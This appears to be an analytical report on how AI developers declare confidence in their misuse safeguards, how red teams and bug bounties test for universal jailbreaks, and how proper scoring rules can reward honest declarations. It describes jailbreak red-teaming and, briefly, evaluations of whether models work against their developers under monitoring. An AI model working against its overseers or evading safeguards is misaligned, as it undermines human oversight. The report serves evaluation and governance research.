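# Self-Reported Confidence in AI Security Evaluations: Incentives for Honesty and Concealment

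## What does a developer declare when it reports confidence in its own safeguards?

Companies that offer powerful AI models to the public build safeguards, which are technical measures to stop the models from helping with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons or cyberattacks. One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down such requests. Another is an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks any that look dangerous. AI security evaluations test how well these safeguards hold up against people trying to get past them.

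In some evaluations, the developer can state how confident it is in each of its safeguards, decide which results carry the most weight, set the test conditions, or exclude things from the test. These choices can reveal to outsiders what the developer privately knows, but they can also keep testers from examining a weak safeguard. There is very little research on these choices in AI specifically, so much of the theory comes from economics and the study of forecasting, and much of the evidence comes from industries such as banking and car manufacturing.

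### How a safeguard evaluation works

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation from start to finish for a hypothetical developer. Experts on a particular threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely paths to harm. A red team (people or programs that test the safeguards by trying to defeat them) then tries to get the AI system to fulfil those requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same system without safeguards). Each red team member's results form a curve that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

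Evaluators often summarize such results as the effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

Besides the red team, the parties are the defender, which is the developer whose safeguards are being tested, and the evaluator, which designs the test and uses its result. The evaluator might be a government institute, an auditor or a regulator. One organisation can fill more than one role. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, the developer evaluates itself. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by contrast, the research nonprofit FAR.AI acted as evaluator and attacked four companies' models with an automated toolkit that sent several hundred thousand prompts.

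Clymer and colleagues propose a policy under which a developer does not release an assistant if its estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, co-wrote the proposal. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents such thresholds as a way to make decisions about release and access transparent.

### Why the defender knows more

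A model's safeguards are rarely equally strong across all categories of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies described a single model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributed the difference to companies deliberately investing in protection against a narrow set of requests. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a company may build an extra monitoring model to counter only one category of request, which leaves the others much more accessible.

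The defender made those investment decisions, so it starts with a fair idea of where its safeguards are weak. It also has private information about them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could give an outside evaluator, including known vulnerabilities, the thresholds at which filters trigger, measurements of filter performance, and transcripts of internal red teaming. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) notes that one strong safeguard may cover a weakness in another. A defender can look for such weaknesses by switching its safeguards on and off one at a time, but an outsider who can attack only the whole stack may never see them.

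External evaluators usually have much less to work with. According to Charnock and colleagues, they often can only send queries and read the answers, and those who evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a leaked list of vulnerabilities would help attackers, but it leaves evaluators dependent on what the developer chooses to tell them. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results, instead of the evidence itself.

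### A running example

A hypothetical defender's safeguards face the same test in four areas. A red team gets a set number of hours in each area, and the safeguards pass if the red team finds no universal jailbreak in that time. The defender has done its own testing and privately believes the following.

| Area | Defender's private probability that its safeguards withstand the test |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95 |
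| Chemistry | 0.80 |
| Cyber | 0.60 |
| Explosives | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the average is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.6625. The weakest area stands at 0.30.

Suppose an attacker wants to do harm, does not much mind how, and has about the same skill and time as the red team. If this attacker picked an area at random, the chance of breaking through would be 1 − 0.6625, or about one in three. An attacker who goes straight to explosives, however, succeeds with probability 0.70. One who doesn't know which area is weak, but has time to try all four, gets through somewhere with probability 0.70 or more, because the chance that all four hold cannot exceed the chance that the weakest one does. (If the four outcomes were independent, the figure would be about 0.86, but they probably aren't, because a jailbreak that works in one area often works in others.) FAR.AI reasons the same way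 about the choice between models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, arguing that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several more.

The lowest number is still not the right summary for every purpose. Some attackers have a fixed aim, and someone set on releasing a pathogen gains nothing from a weakness in the explosives safeguards. Successful attacks could also do more damage in some areas than in others, so an evaluator worried mainly about pandemics might reasonably care more about the 0.95 than about the 0.30. A defender might therefore ask for more attention to biology either because it has something to hide or because its priorities are sensible.

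### Forms of declaration

Declared confidence, in the strict sense, is the defender's own statement, before testing, of how likely each safeguard is to hold. The defender could state this directly by handing over the table of its estimates. More often, a defender reveals its confidence indirectly, through the choices that an evaluation leaves to it.

Under *defender-chosen weighting*, the defender decides how much each tested area counts towards its score. The hypothetical defender could put all the weight on biology, which would raise its expected score from 0.6625 to 0.95 without changing any safeguard.

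Under *self-selected test conditions*, the defender picks the attacks, the time limits, the model version or the success criterion of its own test. Small changes to these conditions can change the result. In one test that the AI Security Institute reports, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, so the same safeguards would have passed a test with a five-hour limit. FAR.AI calls an attack universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A defender that instead required success on every request would record fewer breaks from the same attacks. The choice of model version also matters because evaluators may receive a different version from the one the company releases, a problem that Charnock and colleagues raise even for evaluations of adequate length.

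*Voluntary scoping* goes further by letting the defender decide which systems or risks are tested. If the hypothetical defender leaves out explosives, the average over the three remaining areas rises to about 0.78 and the lowest visible number doubles to 0.60.

These choices are harder to interpret than a stated probability. A reported confidence of 0.95 in biology is a single claim that a test can support or contradict. A heavy weight on biology might mean that the defender trusts its biology safeguards, considers biology the gravest risk, or both, and the evaluator can't tell which from the weight alone.

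### The case for asking, and the case against

A defender's knowledge of its own weaknesses could help an evaluator decide how to use scarce testing time. Suppose an evaluator has 20 expert hours to test the hypothetical defender and, knowing nothing about its weaknesses, gives each of four areas five hours. The evaluator misses a biology jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, and biology passes. Now suppose the defender admits before testing that explosives and cyber are weak. The evaluator can mostly trust this, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness, and can move the ten hours it would have used to confirm those weaknesses to biology and chemistry. Each of these now gets ten hours, which is enough time to find the biology jailbreak.

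Developers sometimes also want to disclose where their safeguards may be weak. A developer that wants its vulnerabilities found before criminals find them has good reason to show testers where to look. Davies's team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and report attacks and fix the vulnerabilities, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake external assessments that no law requires.

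But the defender also gains from a good result, which can mean an earlier release, less attention from regulators and easier sales. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper that argues for independent oversight of AI developers, counts this commercial incentive to deploy among the structural failures of self-evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has gone in other industries. They add that AI developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

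Which consideration wins probably depends on how the answer will be used. A defender risks little by telling a red team in confidence where to look, if it has time to repair whatever the team finds. Being frank directly hurts the defender when the same question comes from a regulator who will publish a score or hold up a launch. A misleading answer would also be hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

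### Overclaiming, strategic underexposure and honest error

A declaration can mislead in two ways, and they call for different defences.

Overclaiming means declaring a safeguard stronger than the defender believes it to be. The hypothetical defender overclaims if it declares 0.70 for explosives while believing 0.30. It misstates its belief and takes some risk, because the evaluator may then test explosives, and the defender believes it has a 70% chance of failing that test.

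Strategic underexposure means arranging an evaluation so that safeguards known to be weak are tested little or not at all. It need not involve any false statement. The defender can declare 0.95 for biology, believe it, pass the test and publish the result, while leaving explosives out of scope or giving it a weight of zero. No test result will contradict the defender, because the test that could do so never takes place. Penalties for false statements therefore do not deter strategic underexposure. The evaluator has to notice what is missing and work out why, and the reason may be innocent, such as cost or lower stakes in that area.

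Both of these require the defender to know its weak points, and sometimes it does not. *The Watchtower Imperative* lists a "familiarity blind spot" separately from the commercial incentive to deploy, which makes sense because people who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it. By the time of its trends report, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbreak that took more than seven hours was new. Presumably at least some of these were unknown to the companies. A defender that had sincerely declared high confidence in those safeguards would have been honest but wrong.

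It helps to keep three numbers apart. Let *q* be the true probability that a safeguard withstands the test, *p* the defender's private belief and *d* the probability it declares. Then

*d* − *q* = (*d* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*).

The difference between what the defender declares and what it believes is overclaiming, and the difference between what it believes and the true value is honest error. If the defender declares 0.70 for explosives, believes 0.30, and the true value is 0.20, the declaration is too high by 0.50, of which 0.40 is overclaiming and 0.10 is honest error.

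An evaluator never observes *p*, so the brackets are hard to tell apart. One failed test reveals little, because safeguards that a defender honestly and correctly rates at 0.95 will still fail one time in twenty. A long record of declarations and outcomes is more useful because it lets the evaluator check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But if safeguards rated at 0.95 hold only 60% of the time, the evaluator can't tell from the record whether the defender was lying or mistaken.

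A proper scoring rule can narrow the gap between the confidence a developer reports and the confidence it has. The rule scores a stated probability against the outcome, so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. But it gives the developer no new information about its safeguards when it makes the declaration. To narrow the gap between the developer's confidence and how well the safeguards work, someone has to attack them in ways the developer has not thought of.

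## Where do AI security evaluations already let the developer choose?

Developers already make most of the choices in evaluations of their safeguards, even when a government body designed the scheme or outside testers carry it out. Schemes differ in how many choices they leave to others.

### The UK institute's five steps

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and the developer does the writing in every step.

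| Step | What the developer writes | Where third parties come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | What the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the attackers and assumptions it has in mind | No stated role |
| 2. Safeguards plan | A description of the safeguards it will use | May get a version without commercially sensitive details |
| 3. Evidence | Results of red teaming and other tests | Gather evidence, or assess what the developer gathered |
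| 4. Reassessment plan | How it will keep testing after release | No stated role |
| 5. Final judgement | A justification that the evidence and the plan are sufficient | May review and criticise the justification |

The requirements determine what counts as passing. UK AISI suggests that developers derive them from their own safety frameworks, commitments or usage policies. For example, a policy that forbids using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The hypothetical defender could leave explosives out of the requirements and still follow the other four steps conscientiously.

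The choice of attacker matters too. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts. A jailbreak that only an expert can find doesn't by itself breach a requirement based on that novice, although it might once the expert posts it online.

Third parties matter most in the evidence step, where UK AISI calls their involvement important. UK AISI lets them either gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's own evidence. A red-teaming company that gathers evidence can find a weakness the developer never mentioned, but a reviewer of the developer's evidence can only criticise the tests the developer ran and may never learn which ones it skipped.

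The developer also makes the final judgement. UK AISI sees value in sharing the justification with relevant third parties and publishing a redacted version, but it gives nobody else a veto. The procedure is also voluntary, though the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, encourages developers to use it. It comes with a template of questions, which could help with strategic underexposure. If several developers used the template, an outsider could at least see which of them had left a question blank.

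### The example safety case

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer goes through these five steps and ends with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from its assistant stays below a stated threshold. The AI Security Institute presents this as one of several possible paths. The developer sets the threshold itself by turning qualitative risk levels, perhaps from its own safety framework, into numbers.

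It then has to estimate how much risk the assistant adds. In simplified form, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × *s*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long different attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates *R* once for a world with its safeguarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the assistant's "uplift". Safeguards lower *s* because getting around them takes time, and some attackers give up before they finish.

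Suppose, for example, that five people a year attempt an attack that takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and 50 days with safeguards, and that anyone who finishes succeeds. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards cut expected successes from 2 a year to 0.5. If 0.2 a year would have succeeded without any assistant, the uplift from the assistant with safeguards is 0.3 successes a year.

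A red team can measure the 20 days but not the attackers' patience, which the developer has to estimate from a survey of experts. If 20% of attackers would persist for 50 days, the uplift nearly triples to 0.8, with the same safeguards and test results. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious assumptions as one remedy, but worry that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

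They also take care over the red team's incentives. Its members have the job of pushing the estimated risk as high as they can, and their pay reflects this:

- **Contractors**, whom the developer hires for their skill at evading safeguards, get a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising their risk score. They should hold no shares in the company and should not stand to gain much from the model's release.
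- **Members of the public** take part through a bounty programme and earn money only for the harmful requests they get the assistant to fulfil.

Both groups can start with whichever requests look easiest, and they can use jailbreaks that others have posted online or are selling. They are penalized if their activity would have triggered an account ban, so they have a reason to hide from the monitoring system as a real attacker would.

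This is a reasonable design, though the developer still hires, pays and grades the people who are supposed to find its flaws. A contractor who hopes for more work may not want to cause a launch delay, and the bonus would have to be large enough to outweigh that. The developer in the example drops contractors who do much worse than the others, which should discourage slacking, but it wouldn't catch a team whose members all hold back a little. The public bounty helps here, because when an outsider finds something the contractors missed, the developer can see that their work fell short.

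Testing continues after release, and the developer gives itself one month to respond when an evaluation predicts that risk will cross the threshold. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month period is arbitrary. In a simulation with example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was enough, but a one-month response would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

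### Bug bounties as tests

In a bug bounty for safeguards, the developer offers to pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. The developer sets the questions, the success criterion, the prize and who may enter, and the participants decide how to attack.

The success criterion leaves more room for choice than one might expect. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to judge whether a participant has extracted the information that a question asks for:

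- Participants don't know the correct answer and pay a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic option, since a real attacker who acts on bad information loses time.
- Participants don't know the answer but can keep submitting without penalty, subject to a rate limit such as one submission every five minutes. According to Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic let participants submit without penalty in one of its bounties.
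- Participants know the answer from the start and only have to make the model produce it. This is the easiest for them, because they can see where the model's answer is wrong.

An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence when participants knew the answers than when wrong guesses carried a heavy penalty. Keeping the answers secret also becomes less effective over time. Regular participants will eventually see questions they have already solved, and if the developer has replaced dangerous questions with milder ones, the answers may be online.

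How the developer adds up the results also matters. Suppose an attack has three stages, with ten questions for each, and a participant gets all the answers for two stages but only one for the third. If every answer counts equally, the participant scores 21 out of 30, or 70%. Clymer and colleagues also mention scoring by the weakest category, which would give this participant 1 out of 10. That makes sense if an attacker needs all three stages. But if the categories are separate routes to harm, the low score hides the fact that the participant got every answer for two of them.

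The prize and the entry rules affect who tries. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they cost less than a novice might conceivably spend, and that threshold suggests a rough minimum for a prize. If a jailbreak sells elsewhere for more than the prize, some of the people best able to find one will have little reason to report it.

### What outside testers may see and publish

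OpenAI says one reason to bring in outside testers is to guard against "self-confirmation". These testers often choose their own methods, but the developer usually decides when they start, what they see and some of what they can publish.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes its members' practice in a report on third-party assessments. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and can ask them to check the developer's own evaluation, test the model with independent methods, or lend expertise to the internal team. Only independent testing lets assessors look for problems however they think best. An assessor who reviews the developer's documents sees how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

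The Forum says that attackers in a test may benefit from documentation of known vulnerabilities, because it saves them from repeating old work, but it also says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. In a voluntary assessment, the developer decides what that minimum is.

The developer also chooses which version of the model outsiders test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates, which reduces the risk of testing something other than the released product. OpenAI also said it reports testers' findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", which lets it decide what is relevant.

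Developers can also review what testers publish. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and disclosed that OpenAI had checked its post before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one reference at OpenAI's request. The reference compared an early draft of an OpenAI paper with the published version, in a passage on how OpenAI had followed up METR's recommendation to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The edit seems minor, but readers know about it only because METR was able to disclose it.

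In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These pilots focus on models during training and internal use, particularly on whether they work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. They do not test whether the public can jailbreak a released model, but they show how much control a developer can keep after inviting in outside evaluators.

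Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks closer to lending expertise than to an independent check.

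Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

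Access to those employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

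By early December the two sides disagreed about the scope itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). It is too early to say who is right. But Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. That right is valuable even if the scope stays narrow, because it lets Apollo tell readers what the assessment left out, which strategic underexposure normally hides.

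### Stated probabilities and scores

None of these schemes has a developer state the probability that a safeguard will hold and then scores that statement against the result. UK AISI's five steps call for requirements, evidence and a justification, all of which a developer can supply without giving a probability.

The example safety case comes closer, because its developer has to estimate expected harm. But that estimate would be very hard to score, since large-scale harm is rare. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 5%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 95% at the developer's rate and about 77% at the true rate, so a clean record would be only weak evidence about which rate is right.

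A forecast of how long it takes to get past the safeguards would be much easier to score. Before testing, the developer could declare, say, an 80% chance that nobody finds a universal jailbreak within 40 hours of work. The red team would find out within weeks whether anyone could, and repeated tests would build a record of calibration. The developer in the safety case already measures how long evasion takes, so it would only have to write down its forecast first.

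OpenAI has begun to move towards safety cases for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists the company's defences at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. A safety case for any of these stages could include a probability that the defences hold, or it could argue only in words that the risk is acceptable.

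Some developers may well make such forecasts internally or include them in risk reports. An evaluator could score a forecast only if the developer had committed to it before the test, in a form the developer couldn't quietly revise afterwards.

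## What happens when the developer sets the weights?

Suppose the hypothetical defender chooses the weights for its four areas, and the evaluator tests all four. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The score is the weighted average of the results, where a result is 1 if the safeguards hold and 0 if they fail.

Each tenth of the total weight that the defender moves from explosives to biology adds 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.065 to the defender's expected score, so the defender puts all the weight on biology and expects a score of 0.95.

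The evaluator learns only which area the defender trusts most. A defender with much weaker safeguards, whose beliefs were 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, would submit the same weights.

Limits on the weights help a little. If no area can count for more than 0.4, the defender chooses 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and expects a score of 0.82. The evaluator could instead fix the weights at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and let the defender assign them to areas. The defender does best by giving larger weights to the areas it is more confident in, so the evaluator gets an honest ranking. But the evaluator doesn't learn how strong any of the safeguards are, and the expected score of 0.77 still makes the defender look better than it is.

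Asking for probabilities instead of weights doesn't solve the problem if the score remains linear. Suppose the defender declares a number *r* for each area and earns *r* if the safeguards hold and 1 − *r* if they fail. For cyber, where it believes the safeguards have a 0.60 chance of holding, honestly declaring 0.60 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but declaring 1 earns 0.60. Brehmer and Gneiting show that under linear rules like this one the best report is always 0 or 1. The defender would declare 1 for biology, chemistry and cyber, and 0 for explosives.

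### A rule that makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if no statement has a better expected score than one's true belief, and *strictly* proper if every other statement has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Strictness matters in practice. Paying an expert $5 whatever happens is also proper, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

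The best-known strictly proper rule is quadratic. Let *s* be 1 if the safeguards hold and 0 if they fail. For each area the defender earns

1 − (*r* − *s*)².

A declaration of 0.70 therefore earns 0.91 if the safeguards hold and 0.51 if they fail. If the defender privately believes that they will hold with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

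The defender controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and lowers the score otherwise. For explosives, declaring the true belief of 0.30 gives an expected score of 0.79, while overclaiming at 0.70 gives 0.63. A small exaggeration, such as declaring 0.35 instead of 0.30, lowers the expected score by only 0.0025.

This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. It is often written as a penalty, where lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature follows that convention.

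### Accuracy and strength

The quadratic rule has a serious flaw for security use. It rewards the defender for knowing how its safeguards will perform, whether they perform well or badly. A safeguard that the defender believes will hold with probability 0.95 has an expected score of 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525, and so does one that the defender believes will hold with probability 0.05.

In the running example, explosives even scores higher than cyber (0.79 against 0.76), because the defender is less sure what will happen in cyber. Worse, the defender could switch off its explosives safeguards, declare a confidence of 0 and be certain to score 1. Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer can change the outcome it is predicting by weakening its own safeguards.

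A small change fixes this. Under the rule

2*sr* − *r*²,

a defender with belief *p* expects 2*pr* − *r*², which equals *p*² − (*r* − *p*)². Misreporting costs exactly as much as before, so the rule is also strictly proper, but an honest defender now expects *p*², which rises with the strength of the safeguard.

| Area | Private belief | Expected score for honesty, 1 − (*r* − *s*)² | Expected score for honesty, 2*sr* − *r*² |
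|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95 | 0.9525 | 0.9025 |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cyber | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Explosives | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The two formulas differ by 1 − *s*, so the quadratic rule gives the defender one extra point whenever a safeguard fails. That point doesn't depend on the declaration, so subtracting it removes the reward for failing without changing the incentive for honesty.

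*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) uses the rule 2*sr* − *r*² for a problem much like this one. In its main example, students who want high grades report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. Meir et al. note that failing a retest on purpose can't help a student under their schemes, because a better result always raises the grade.

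They would also like the grade to match the student's true competence, which *p*² does not. A safeguard that holds 30% of the time gets only 0.09. They therefore use a family of rules with an adjustable exponent *α*,

*α s r*^(*α* − 1) − (*α* − 1)*r*^*α*,

under which honesty earns *p*^*α* on average. Setting *α* = 2 gives the rule above. With *α* = 1.1, the explosives safeguards expect about 0.27, which is much closer to 0.30. However, overclaiming at 0.70 now costs only about 0.015, compared with 0.16 before. At *α* = 1 the score is simply the test result, and the declaration no longer matters. An evaluator that wants the score to track strength closely has to accept a weaker incentive for honesty.

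### Honest scoring with weights that sum to one

An evaluator might try to combine this rule with defender-chosen weighting by requiring the four declarations to sum to one. The defender's beliefs sum to 2.65, so it can't declare them all and has to find the best compromise.

Its total expected score is the sum of the *p*² terms, which it can't change, minus the sum of the (*r* − *p*)² terms. The best weights are therefore the permitted ones that lie closest to its beliefs. To find them, the defender subtracts the same amount from each belief and replaces any negative result with zero. If it spread the excess of 1.65 over all four areas, it would subtract 0.4125 from each, which would put explosives below zero. So explosives gets zero and the other three, which sum to 2.35, share an excess of 1.35. Subtracting 0.45 from each gives

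| Area | Private belief | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Cyber | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Explosives | 0.30 | 0 |

This is better than putting everything on biology. The evaluator can read off the gaps between the top three areas, since biology is 0.15 above chemistry in both columns. But a defender whose beliefs are 0.30 lower in every area (0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0) would choose the same weights, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart before it sees the test results.

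Explosives also no longer affects the score, because an area with *r* = 0 earns zero whether its safeguards hold or fail. The evaluator can infer only that the defender rates explosives at least 0.15 below cyber, and even that requires being sure that the defender chose its weights to maximize the score.

The problem is the requirement that the numbers sum to one, which only makes sense for a question with exactly one true answer, such as which area the red team will break first. The four safeguards could all hold or all fail, so the simplest remedy is to ask for a separate probability for each and score each one. If some areas matter more, the evaluator can multiply their scores by fixed amounts, which it should set before it sees the declarations. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper rules is itself proper, so the defender still does best by being honest about every area. The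 evaluator must score every area, because scoring only some can bring back the incentive to misreport.

### The general result

The two rules belong to a much larger family. McCarthy stated the general result in 1956, Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous form. For a yes-or-no event, and apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from a convex function *G*, which is a curve that never bends downwards. The defender earns

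*G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the safeguards hold, and *G*(*r*) − *r G*′(*r*) if they fail,

where *G*′ is the slope of the curve. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve bends upwards everywhere, with no straight stretches.

A graph of *G* from 0 to 1 shows why this works. By declaring *r*, the defender picks the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. The defender's expected score is the height of that line at its true belief *p*. Because the curve bends upward, the line lies below it everywhere except at *r*. The defender therefore gets the highest expected score, *G*(*p*), only by declaring *r* = *p*.

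The evaluator can choose *G* to suit its purpose. The quadratic rule comes from *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p* + *p*², which is equally high at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and 2*sr* − *r*² comes from *G*(*p*) = *p*², which rises from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. The logarithmic rule, another common choice, has no lower limit, so a defender that declares certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity.

Convexity also means that a small improvement to a strong safeguard can raise the defender's score more than a larger improvement to a weak one. Under the rule 2*sr* − *r*², raising the biology safeguards from 0.95 to 1 adds 0.0975 to the defender's expected score. Raising explosives from 0.30 to 0.40 adds only 0.07, although the improvement is twice as large and in the area that an attacker would pick. No strictly proper rule for a single area can make the rewards for strength diminish as the safeguard gets stronger, because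 the expected score from honest declarations is always convex. The evaluator can soften the effect by adding a fixed bonus for every safeguard that holds. With a bonus of 2, the improvement in explosives adds 0.27 and the one in biology about 0.20. The bonus doesn't depend on the declaration, so declaring honestly still gives the defender the highest expected score.

Proper rules can also focus on particular thresholds. Suppose a regulator cares only whether a safeguard has more than a 90% chance of holding. It could ask the defender whether the chance is above or below 90%, and pay nothing for "below". For "above", it could pay 0.1 if the safeguard holds and charge 0.9 if it fails. The defender then expects to gain from saying "above" only if it believes the chance exceeds 90%. Gneiting and Raftery, following earlier work by Schervish, show how to build proper rules by combining many such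 bets at different thresholds. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally.

### Defenders that dislike risk

All of these results assume that the defender cares only about its average score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, says this assumption is often unrealistic for people. Savage thought it tolerable for moderate sums, but a company waiting to launch its main product may have more at stake.

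A risk-averse defender will give up some of its average score to make the result more predictable. Under the quadratic rule, the difference between its score when a safeguard holds and its score when the safeguard fails is 2*r* − 1. Declaring 0.5 makes the two scores equal and removes the risk, so risk aversion pulls declarations towards 0.5. Carvalho cites 1970 work by Winkler and Murphy that found this pattern, and the opposite one for forecasters who like risk.

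Under 2*sr* − *r*², the difference is 2*r*, so the safe declaration is 0 and risk aversion pulls every declaration down. For example, suppose a defender values a score of *x* at 1 − e^(−*x*), a standard way to model aversion to risk. It would make roughly these declarations:

| Private belief | Declaration under 1 − (*r* − *s*)² | Declaration under 2*sr* − *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
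| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

For an evaluator worried about overclaiming, errors on the low side are probably less harmful. But an evaluator that doesn't know how much the defender dislikes risk can't tell whether a report of 0.79 is the defender's actual confidence or a figure lowered out of caution.

A pass mark can push declarations the other way. Suppose the defender benefits only if it scores at least 0.9 on explosives under 2*sr* − *r*². If it honestly declares a 0.30 chance that the safeguards hold, it can score at most 0.51 and is certain to miss the mark. If it declares 0.70 instead, it scores 0.91 when the safeguards hold, so it passes with probability 0.30. The rule is still proper for a defender that wants a high average score, but this defender benefits only from reaching the pass mark.

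In principle the evaluator can correct for attitudes to risk. Winkler showed in 1969 how to adjust a forecaster's payments to fit their utility function, which describes how much they value each amount, but the evaluator would have to know that function. Even then, as Carvalho shows, people who treat small chances as larger than they are will report distorted probabilities, and the evaluator would also need to measure this distortion to undo it. Keeping the stakes of each score modest seems more practical.

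### Evidence from examinations

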